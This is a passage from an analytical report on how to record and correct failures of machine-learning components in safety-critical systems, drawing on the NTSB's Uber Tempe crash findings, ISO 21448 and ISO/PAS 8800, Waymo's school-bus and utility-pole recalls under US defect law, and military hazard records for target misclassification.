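- The woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

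None of these is a fault in the classifier. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect in the car. The detailed findings do mention the classifier, in a criticism of Uber's risk management. NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the expected risk from its system's "functional limitations", including the system's inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path.

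The investigators described the labels in detail but not the training data or weights that produced them. NTSB gave two explanations for why the system never labeled the victim a "pedestrian", and they do not fit together well. In its account of the recorded data, NTSB says this happened because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. If so, an engineer would look for the fault in the design. In its later analysis, NTSB treats correct classification as hard for any such system and applies the crosswalk rule only to predicting paths. In that case, nobody has publicly explained why the classifier failed. NTSB did not need to choose between the two explanations, because its main conclusions hold under either.

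NTSB also states that it does not assign fault or blame, by which it means legal responsibility. It still had to choose which cause to put first, and Marc Green disputes that choice in *Death By Uber 4*. He finds it inexplicable that the agency described how routine driving inevitably erodes vigilance, then named the operator as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. His objection has some force, since NTSB itself wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But Uber prohibited phone use, and an attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to react.

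### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The table lists the changes Uber made and the problems they addressed.

| Part of the system | Problem in the crash | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Unstable labels, never "pedestrian" | Newer software gave the right label in a simulation of the crash |
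| Path prediction | A new label discarded the tracking history | The software keeps earlier positions when the label changes |
| Path prediction | Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | They can have that goal |
| Emergency response | One second without braking, and no hard braking just to reduce harm | No suppression; the car brakes even if it cannot avoid the collision |
| Volvo's braking system | Switched off | Stays on; Uber moved its radars to another frequency |
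| Operators | One person, whom supervisors seldom checked | Two people, and a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
| Organisation | No safety division or formal safety plan | A separate safety department, and work on a safety management system |

Only the first row concerns the classifier, and it is the only one without a specific correction. The other rows describe design choices or working practices that Uber could change without retraining anything. Uber also quadrupled its limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the new limit and no suppression, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 25 mph, even without recognising the emergency any earlier.

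Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version also included changes not listed in the table, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from a better classifier. The simulation also covers only one crash, whose details the developers already knew. Testing the software on data from many other people pushing bicycles would give better evidence that Uber had removed the hazard beyond this one case.

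Several different changes could have saved the woman, just as several layers of SqueezeNet could each be repaired. In the Uber case, however, an engineer can explain why each change would help and what its drawbacks would be. For example, keeping the tracking history may cause false alarms when the sensors confuse two objects, and prompt braking may cause them when the sensors detect an object that is not there. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after the changes, but its vehicles were then driving at 25 mph instead of 45.

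The NTSB recommended that Uber finish its safety management system. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed this recommendation in April 2024. Another developer had acquired the Uber group by then.

### Accidents in which the parts work as specified

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory for accidents like this one in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that complex systems can cause accidents even when every component meets its specification, because the specification left something out or the components interact in a way that nobody planned. Engineers traditionally looked for a chain of events that began with a broken part or a human mistake.

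One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, sensors in its legs produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and the software treated the signal as contact with the ground and shut down the engines too early. The sensors and the software both behaved as designed.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system must obey constraints; for example, a car must not drive into a person. Controllers, which may be people, software or organisations, enforce these constraints by giving commands. Each controller relies on a model of the thing it controls and on feedback that keeps the model accurate. Control can fail in four ways: the controller does not give a command that safety requires; it gives a command that causes a hazard; it gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops a command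 too soon or continues it too long.

In Tempe, the software was the controller that operated the car directly. Its model represented the woman as stationary or moving along the next lane, so it gave no command to brake. When the model finally put her in front of the car, the software followed its rule for emergencies and withheld the command. The operator, a second controller, was getting no feedback because she was looking at her phone. Uber's managers were supposed to control the operators and could get feedback from a driver-facing camera, but they rarely reviewed the recordings. Arizona could have controlled Uber, but it did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing with an operator on board.

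The NTSB's findings fit this description closely, including its criticism of Uber and the state. But Tempe is not a pure example, because the operator broke a rule, which means one component did not work as specified. Leveson would ask why the system depended on a rule that nobody enforced. The classifier's labels were also wrong by any ordinary standard, even though no diagnostic check reported a failure.

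A weakness of the theory is that analysts can describe almost any accident afterward as inadequate control. That description does not help an engineer decide which of the four controllers to improve first. The theory is most useful before an accident, when analysts can go through each command and ask what would happen if it came late or not at all. "Brake" would be an obvious command to start with, and by asking this about it they would have found the one-second suppression.

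### Functional insufficiency and triggering conditions

Carmakers have a more specific vocabulary for hazards without a malfunction. It comes from *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually known as ISO 21448. ISO's older standard on functional safety, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems and assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and covers functions that depend on sensing the surroundings. Its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where the problem is relevant.

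ISO defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. Either kind contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse, only when a triggering condition activates it. Such an insufficiency resembles the dormant fault described by Avižienis and colleagues. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and "misclassification by algorithm" is one possible performance insufficiency.

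The terms apply to the Tempe crash as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition in the scenario that starts the system's hazardous reaction | A person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk |
| Performance insufficiency | A limit on technical capability | The classifier could not keep a stable label or recognise a pedestrian |
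| Insufficiency of specification | A specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to the hazard | The software discarded the tracking history, allowed for no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and withheld braking |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle does as a result | The SUV continued towards her at over 40 mph |
| Indirect misuse | Unintended use that makes the hazard harder to control | The operator watched a television show |

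ISO notes that harm involving indirect misuse typically requires two functional insufficiencies, one that makes the vehicle behave dangerously and one that prevents it from detecting the misuse. Uber's car had both. Its camera recorded the operator looking down, but nothing in the car warned her.

The standard did not apply to Uber's test. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019, a year after the crash, and the 2022 edition covers vehicles in series production, not prototypes. The table therefore does not show that Uber violated anything.

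The crash shows how much the distinction between a fault and an insufficiency depends on what the developer intended. The NTSB describes the loss of tracking history as part of the design, which makes it an insufficiency. If Uber's specification had required the software to keep the history and a programmer had forgotten to write that step, the same behaviour would have been a systematic fault under ISO 26262. The woman would have been in the same danger, and the correction to the code might have been identical. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they require different measures. Developers can find a forgotten step by checking the code against its specification, but someone has to question the specification itself to find a flaw in it.

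### Where learned components fit

The two kinds of insufficiency are harder to separate in a learned component. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification for such a component is its set of training examples, which will always be incomplete. Suppose a classifier fails to recognise people pushing bicycles because its training data included too few of them. An engineer could call this a performance insufficiency, because the classifier cannot do the task, or an insufficiency of specification, because the examples did not cover the task. Either way, the engineer would probably start by collecting more examples.

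ISO addressed learned components directly in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which builds on both earlier standards. It covers three sources of dangerous behaviour in a vehicle's AI components: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO 21448 had already used "output insufficiency" for what an element produces when a triggering condition activates its insufficiency. The changing labels in Tempe are a good example. A coding mistake in a training program would be a systematic error, and a flipped bit in a stored weight would be a random hardware error. An investigator with this scheme could record a wrong label without first claiming that anyone had made a mistake, but would still have to rule out the other two sources.

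The more general technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technologies by how far existing functional-safety standards can cover them. Engineers can apply those standards unchanged to some technologies. Others need additional methods, and no adequate methods are yet known for the rest.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, accept that a learned component can give a wrong output even if its developers followed a completely reliable process. They note that ISO 21448 treats such an output as a performance limitation, but one of their proposed designs treats it like a component failure, so that engineers can protect against it with redundancy. Three or more networks, built by different teams with different data, would do the same task. This protection depends on the networks making independent mistakes, which is doubtful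 if they all learn the same misleading patterns.

The National Academies recommend designing the whole system to allow for wrong outputs, because learned perception "will never be perfect". A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach, which may give its sensors a better view. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should leave it a wide margin. In Tempe, the repeated changes of label were a sign of uncertainty. Under this advice the car would have slowed down, but Uber's software treated the object as new and stationary after each change. The National Academies also conclude that cautious design is not enough, and that learned components must be redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for.

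In October 2025, ISO 21448 reached stage 90.92, ISO's code for a standard that is to be revised. The 2022 text remains the published edition, and the identical British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has the status "Current, Under Review". ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, since ISO issues such specifications for an initial three years and then decides whether to extend, replace or withdraw them.

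### Whether the category excuses a design failure

Critics may object that "functional insufficiency" is a gentler name for bad design. A developer who forgot about jaywalkers could call the omission a limitation of the car, as if it were a physical limit like the range of a radar. The Tempe evidence makes that hard to accept, because Uber expected its operators to handle jaywalkers but had not properly designed its software to do so. Uber trained operators for jaywalkers with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

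*NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system-safety mailing list signed PBL, draws a similar conclusion. It argues that hazard identification would surely have shown the object categories to be unsuitable, because pedestrians are well known to be vulnerable road users. NTSB's analysis suggests that the main omission was in the goals rather than the categories, but the argument applies equally well to goals.

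ISO requires a developer to do more than name an insufficiency, which answers the objection. The standard has separate clauses for identifying insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, modifying the function to reduce the risk, evaluating known and unknown scenarios, deciding whether to release the vehicle, and monitoring it in use. The measures it lists include modifying the system, restricting the function and addressing foreseeable misuse. Uber did all three after the crash by keeping the tracking history, lowering the maximum speed and monitoring the operator's attention. A developer following the standard should have considered these measures before anyone was hurt.

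Without the category, an assessor who looked only for malfunctions could have confirmed that the software discarded the history and suppressed braking as its designers intended, and found nothing wrong with the design. In that respect, ISO 21448 makes developers responsible for more than ISO 26262 does.

This answer seems right about what the standard requires, but less reassuring about what developers will do. The standard requires the absence of "unreasonable" risk, and ISO leaves the developer to specify the criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. A developer could identify an insufficiency, choose a lenient criterion, and release the vehicle without fixing it. Only a regulator or a court could stop the release or order a correction, because ISO has no power to do either.

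## Waymo's school bus recall and the legal meaning of a defect

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a carmaker to correct a vehicle. Manufacturers must also recall vehicles when they find a safety defect, even without an order. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled the software of 3,067 driverless cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo had to provide a remedy but did not first have to show what had gone wrong inside any model.

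### A defect in performance

Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". The definition is circular, but it covers performance as well as parts. The same section defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents that occur because of a vehicle's design, construction or performance. So a car that drives dangerously can have a safety defect even if every part is sound and every instruction runs as written, which means a functional insufficiency could also qualify.

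A recall can begin in two ways under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government and the owners. The government can also make that decision itself, after hearing the manufacturer's objections, and order a recall. Either way, the manufacturer must remedy the defect free of charge. For a vehicle, *49 USC 30120* allows repair, replacement or a refund.

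The notice must include a clear description of the defect, an evaluation of the risk and the steps for obtaining a remedy. The statute does not list the cause among these contents, but it allows the government to ask for more by regulation, and NHTSA's report form has a box for the cause. The manufacturer has five working days to report after deciding that a defect affects safety. Under *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, it can send some of the details later, as they become available. In guidance on automated technologies, NHTSA (2016) treats a known root cause in software as enough to establish a defect, but the statute does not require a known cause.

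### How the cars came to pass the buses

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car had no safety operator on board, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*. It stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front near children who were getting off and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the box for the cause is blank. The company did explain the behaviour, though, in its description of the defect:

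1. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. The driving software predicted what other road users intended to do. A release dated 20 August 2025 had changed the method for these predictions, and the software now sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. An older feature, which Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up public buses and school buses, then made the car move.
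4. The car passed the bus while its signals were still active.

This account describes no misclassification. The cars were stopping for the bus, so they had presumably recognised it. Waymo also does not say whether a neural network made the predictions.

The feature for clearing the way had been in the software before August, but Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The feature could be what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, which the new predictions activated. The fault could also lie in the predictions, since the feature had apparently done no harm without them. An update to a neural network can similarly introduce new misclassifications, but Waymo did not say whether this update involved retraining.

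The remedy changed the software's priorities so that a car should stay stopped for a school bus even if the software determines that the car is blocking another vehicle. Waymo did not report restoring the old prediction method, so the software may still make the wrong predictions, but without the same effect. If so, the remedy corrected the problem in a different part of the software from where it began, much as a second sensor on the drone could make up for a wrong label without changing the network.

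Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September. In October its engineers identified the behaviour while analysing an increase in cases of cars passing school buses. They installed the new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed it on 10 December, more than three weeks after updating the last car. Because Waymo owned every car, it had no outside owners to notify.

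On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a long list of questions that Waymo had to answer or risk civil penalties. NHTSA asked for the causal factors and failure mechanisms, an explanation of the software's decisions in each incident, and Waymo's method for "detecting and classifying stopped school buses". Waymo could therefore complete a recall while NHTSA was still investigating the cause.

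### The utility pole

Waymo's recall of June 2024 followed a single collision. An empty car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
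- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

| | Utility pole, 2024 | School buses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 672 | 3,067 |
| Entry in the box for the cause | "NR" (not reported) | Blank |
| Explanation elsewhere in the filing | Four conditions that had to coincide | New predictions triggered an existing feature at the wrong time |
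| Remedy | Software that responds better to poles, and road edges added to the map | Staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way |
| First known event to last car updated | 16 days | 56 days |
| Last car updated to filing | 4 days | 23 days |

The map error is the easiest part of either cause to state. Waymo had specifications for its maps, and part of the remedy was to make the map meet them near poles. Anyone with the map and the specification could look at the alley and see that an edge was missing. GAO's staff could check the Patriot's clock in a similar way, by comparing a stored number with the right one. The effect of the correction is also easy to predict, because the collision required all four conditions. Adding the edge should prevent it whatever damage score the pole gets.

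The low damage score is harder to explain. The Robot Report described it as a software error that the update corrects, but Waymo did not explain in its filing how the software calculates the score or why this pole got a low one. The score might come from a neural network or a hand-written rule. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicle safety, asks how low scores for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The answer matters more for preventing future defects than for correcting this one.

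The engineers had no comparable object to inspect in the school bus case. Whether a car is about to hold up a bus depends on what the bus driver will do next, so a prediction can look reasonable at the time and still be wrong. The behaviour also came from two functions together. The change between releases helped the engineers, since the cars had not behaved this way before. The school bus filing therefore gives a better history of the cause than the pole filing does, but neither explains the first wrong output, which was a low score for the pole and a mistaken prediction for the school buses.

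### Violations after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, had been using cameras on its buses to record violations. In a November 2025 letter, the district counted 19 by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo told the district in writing that software updates were in place. According to the recall filing, installation only began that day and took until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software.

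That explanation does not cover the later incidents. The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials had pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November. Education Week (2026) put the district's total at 23 by late January. Four more incidents in about nine weeks, including the winter holiday, is well below 1.5 a week, which suggests that the update helped but did not remove the hazard.

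One of the January incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

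The wrong answer came from a person, and the November update would not obviously have helped, because it concerned cars that moved to avoid blocking another vehicle. Stopping and requesting an answer gave the car some protection against its own uncertainty, but it then relied on a single reply. The recall addressed one causal factor, but the hazard had at least one more, so Waymo could have described the August problem correctly, fixed it completely, and still had cars passing school buses.

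On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The agency will also try to determine what caused these later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

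NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the update is good evidence that the hazard remained, but not that the update did nothing. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November and about 28 weeks from then to the end of May. At a steady weekly rate, three quarters of the incidents would have come after the update. Even if the rate had halved after the update, most of them would still have come after it.

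### Waymo's record and the missing rate

Waymo defends itself partly by citing its overall safety record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, as saying that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* attributes an equivalent 92% reduction to the company, along with 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Waymo also reported that the behaviour behind the recall had caused no collisions, and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Bot Mutiny reports that, after NHTSA opened the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

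If these figures are right, taking the cars off the road could lead to more deaths, even if some of them pass stopped school buses. Human drivers also pass stopped buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

But the overall figures do not measure how the cars behave around school buses, because those encounters are a tiny part of their driving. A car could have an excellent record across millions of miles and still be worse than a person at this task. The absence of citations since March is more relevant, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a car that passes a bus with no camera may never get a ticket.

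The most useful figure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update, compared with the same rate for human drivers. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, so the agency may be able to calculate Waymo's rate. Without that rate, critics can point to the violations that continued after the update even if Waymo is right that its vehicles improved.

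Rather than wait for such a comparison, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. Education Week reports that Atlanta's schools made a similar request. Stopping at those times would have kept most of the cars away from most of the buses, whatever was causing the violations, but it would have reduced service in the mornings and afternoons.

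### When a remedy counts as complete

Installing new software is weaker evidence of a successful repair than replacing a cracked brake hose with a sound one, because the new version may not behave as its developers expect. NHTSA nevertheless reported in December 2025 that Waymo had repaired all affected vehicles by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo's filing mentions "successful validation" of the update but gives no test results. The recall query began almost a year after the last installation.

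It is hard to tell how much the law sped up the original correction, since Waymo had finished it before filing the recall. But the law left the company little room to argue that software working as designed has no defect, and it gave NHTSA a reason to return to the case when the violations continued. A rule requiring Waymo to find the full cause before changing the software might have delayed an update that seems to have prevented some violations.

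Waymo's more recent recalls include restrictions on where its cars may drive. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, Waymo wrote that its cars might enter freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Failing to recognise the zone could involve a misclassification, but Waymo did not have to decide between the two explanations before acting. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, as NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement. In a May recall over flooded roads, Waymo had likewise tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, but NHTSA still asked for the missing description of the final remedy.

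In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and the company halted freeway driving across the country. Waymo then filed two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that update two weeks before filing. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Keeping the cars off freeways is a blunt measure, but it is easier to verify than a software update because anyone can see whether a Waymo is on a freeway.

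## Recording and correcting a misclassification in a military hazard record

Waymo completed its school bus recall without filling in the box for the cause. But a military program whose contract asks for causal factors has to enter one in the hazard record, and the entry affects what its engineers do next. A 2021 Air Force experiment shows how much the choice of causal factor can matter.

### A target-recognition test from 2021

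Defense One described the experiment in December 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, citing Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The Air Force first tried an experimental target-recognition program on oblique views from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile, and the program performed well. When the Air Force used another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

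The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not a test result. If that confidence had been well calibrated, about nine in ten labels would have been right. But a classifier's confidence is usually its largest softmax output, and training raises that output on the training pictures without checking whether it is justified on other kinds of pictures.

Simpson said this was not the algorithm's fault, because the Air Force had given it "the wrong training data". That is plausible, but the test as he described it changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once. Engineers could have tried oblique views of several missiles and overhead views of one to find out which change caused the errors, which they would need to know before choosing what pictures to collect. Those pictures may be hard to collect, since it is easier to photograph pedestrians for a self-driving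 car than Chinese or Russian missiles for a weapon.

The experiment is five years old and does not show how well current models recognise missiles. Few later military results are public. In March 2026 Air Force Times repeated Pentagon figures that Bloomberg had published in 2024 on Maven, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in conflicts, adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder Maven. None of these figures distinguishes dangerous mistakes from harmless ones.

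### A record for the truck

Suppose the drone's network displays a text label beside each vehicle on an operator's video screen. In a test, it labels a civilian truck "military vehicle", and the program opens a hazard record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The operator may treat a civilian vehicle as a target because of a wrong label |
| Mishap | An attack kills the people in the vehicle |
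| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Software control category | 2, Semi-autonomous |
| Software criticality index | 1 |
| Work required | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Cause | Still to be decided |

Choosing the control category takes some judgement. The analyst chose category 2 because the operator has ten seconds to act and sees only the label and a blurred picture. With more time and several independent sources of information, the same network would be in category 3, the index would be 2, and the standard would not require analysis of the code. Having an operator at the screen is therefore not enough to take the function out of the highest index.

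The severity, category and index do not depend on whether the software is learned. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore found no gap in this part of the method when they tried it on an invented robot delivery system in a Navy study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). The difficulty starts with the work that the index requires.

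### What analysis of the code can establish

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies Navy weapons as safe, has raised this problem. Nagy and Sivapragasam list its questions, including what it means "to perform architecture, design, or code analysis" on such a system. The office points out that even the developer may have a limited understanding of how the network works. It also asks how to build rigor into the training code and whether that is necessary.

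The earlier cases suggest that software analysis is necessary, and there are two programs to analyse. One runs on the drone, where it prepares each picture, performs the network's arithmetic and displays the label. A reviewer can check that it loads the approved weights, scales the pixels as the training program did, and puts each label beside the right vehicle. If a programmer had listed the class names in the wrong order, the screen could show "military vehicle" whenever "civilian truck" had the highest score. A reviewer could find this error by reading a few lines of code, and the correction would work for every truck.

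The other is the training program, where a reviewer can check that each picture stays paired with its recorded class, that the loss function suits the task, and that the training set contains no test pictures.

Modified condition/decision coverage, a common measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, is of little use here. Nagy and Sivapragasam mention it as an example of the work that index 1 requires. It calls for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The main calculation in a simple network may contain only one such decision, which replaces a negative sum with zero, and the program applies it to millions of sums. A single picture would probably produce both outcomes, so the tester could report full coverage of that code after one picture without learning whether the network classifies trucks correctly.

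Neither review explains why the network gave this picture this label. An engineer could print out every multiplication, but even a complete and correct printout would show only that the numbers add up to a higher score for "military vehicle". *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the Navy, describes the same limit in decision trees, a much simpler kind of AI. One can follow a decision through a large tree node by node without learning why the tree has that structure.

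The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) agrees that an auditor cannot judge whether a model is safe by looking at its code, but it also finds that assurance practices for human-written software apply to software with learned components. These findings are compatible if the practices are necessary but not sufficient. The practices would catch the misordered class names but not a network that has learned to rely on dirt roads.

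The U.S. Air Force's 2022 airworthiness advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, similarly warns that the usual testing and analysis may be insufficient for neural networks in safety-critical functions. It says program offices may need special architectures and tailored criteria but does not specify either, and it advises offices to consult the service's airworthiness experts early.

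Nagy and Sivapragasam think it is probably impossible to complete all the work that index 1 requires for a learned function. A program that could not complete it would have to seek formal acceptance of a High contribution to risk or change the design. They recommend a design that gives the network less control. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, argue that involving a human lowers the criticality, so "no code check is required".

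Moving the truck display to category 3 follows from the standard only if the person has enough time and independent information to catch a wrong label. The move does not change the network, and reviewing both programs would still be wise because misordered class names would be just as wrong in category 3.

### What to enter as the cause

There are at least five plausible entries for the truck. Each requires different evidence and leads to different work.

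| Entry | Evidence for it | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| Software defect | A reviewer finds a mistake in the code on the drone or in the training program | Corrects the code, retrains if necessary and repeats the tests |
| Data gap | The error rate is high for a kind of picture that is scarce in the training set | Collects such pictures, retrains and tests on new ones |
| Functional insufficiency | The code and data are as planned, but the system cannot separate the classes well enough for this use | Changes the sensor, the network or the function |
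| Use outside the trained conditions | The picture comes from an angle, sensor or region that the developers had excluded | Enforces the limits, or extends them with new data and tests |
| The misclassification itself | The label was wrong and could contribute to a mishap | Protects against wrong labels in general and keeps looking for the mechanism |

The Air Force experiment fits two of these entries. Simpson's explanation is a data gap, and the remedy would be to collect overhead pictures. But if the developers had specified the program for oblique views only, the same result would be use outside the trained conditions. The Air Force could then have restricted the program to oblique views immediately, without retraining it. The choice of entry depends more on whether anyone wrote down the angles the program was meant for than on the network itself.

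An investigator who has not looked very hard may also be tempted to record a data gap. Kroll and Berzins note that people often attribute the failures of learned models to "bad data", and they argue that data are made rather than found, since somebody chose the sensors, places and classes. An entry such as "The collection plan included no views steeper than 60 degrees" is more useful to an engineer than "Insufficient training data" because it identifies a decision that somebody can change.

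Nagy and Miller reproduce a list of 31 root causes of AI system failures, which could help an investigator look beyond the first plausible cause. Seven concern the training data, four concern how developers validated it, and four concern the learning algorithm. The other 16 concern the data in use, the complexity of operations, the operators, and attacks. The list has no separate entry for ordinary coding mistakes, so the investigator would have to add one.

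Devoid and Middendorf (2024), in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, favour something like the last entry in the table. They call a misclassification a hazard source in itself, because it may contribute to another hazard. This lets program staff begin protecting people as soon as they know a label was wrong, but there is a danger that the investigation ends there. Devoid and Middendorf guard against this by requiring four analyses, covering the data, the model, the operating conditions and how the component fits into the larger system.

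They also treat AI separately because they consider its outputs nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can give different results, but this reason is weaker. A network with fixed weights will normally repeat its wrong label when given the same input, so an investigator can reproduce the truck's misclassification and should try to.

An attack on the wrong target can happen without a wrong label. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. At least 168 people died, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. Many people suspected AI, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. According to CNN's sources, US Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. In late March,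 members of Congress were still waiting for an official explanation.

If that account is right, even the best possible image classifier would not have prevented the strike, and recording the cause as "AI" would have led engineers to look for the fault in the wrong place. Recording it as "software" would be little better, because the standard's definition of software includes computer data and so arguably covers both an outdated entry in a targeting database and a network's weights.

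The record for the truck can, and probably should, list several causes, any of which an engineer could act on. The causes might be that the network labels civilian trucks on dirt roads as military vehicles, that the training set contains few such trucks, and that the operator has no second source of information.

### Two readings of Table B-I

Table B-I in the standard's guidance is used to rate how much "a software implementation or software design defect" contributes to risk. The rating depends largely on how many independent safeguards would still stand between the defect and a mishap. It is unclear whether the table covers a learned misclassification.

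On a narrow reading, a defect is a departure from what the developers intended. The code ran as written and training went as planned, so there is no defect and the misclassification gets no row in the hazard record. On a broad reading, the weights are software because they are computer data, and the developers' choices of pictures, classes and network structure, which produced those weights, are a design. If that design produces labels that are unsuitable for the job, there is a design defect and the misclassification gets a row. The two readings give different answers in only some cases.

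| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The display code has the class names in the wrong order | Has a row | Has a row |
| The training program pairs pictures with the wrong classes | Has a row, if a program that never runs on the drone counts | Has a row |
| The training set lacks overhead views | No row | Has a row |
| Two classes give the same sensor readings, and the classifier is the best possible | No row | Has a row, unless a defect requires a better alternative |

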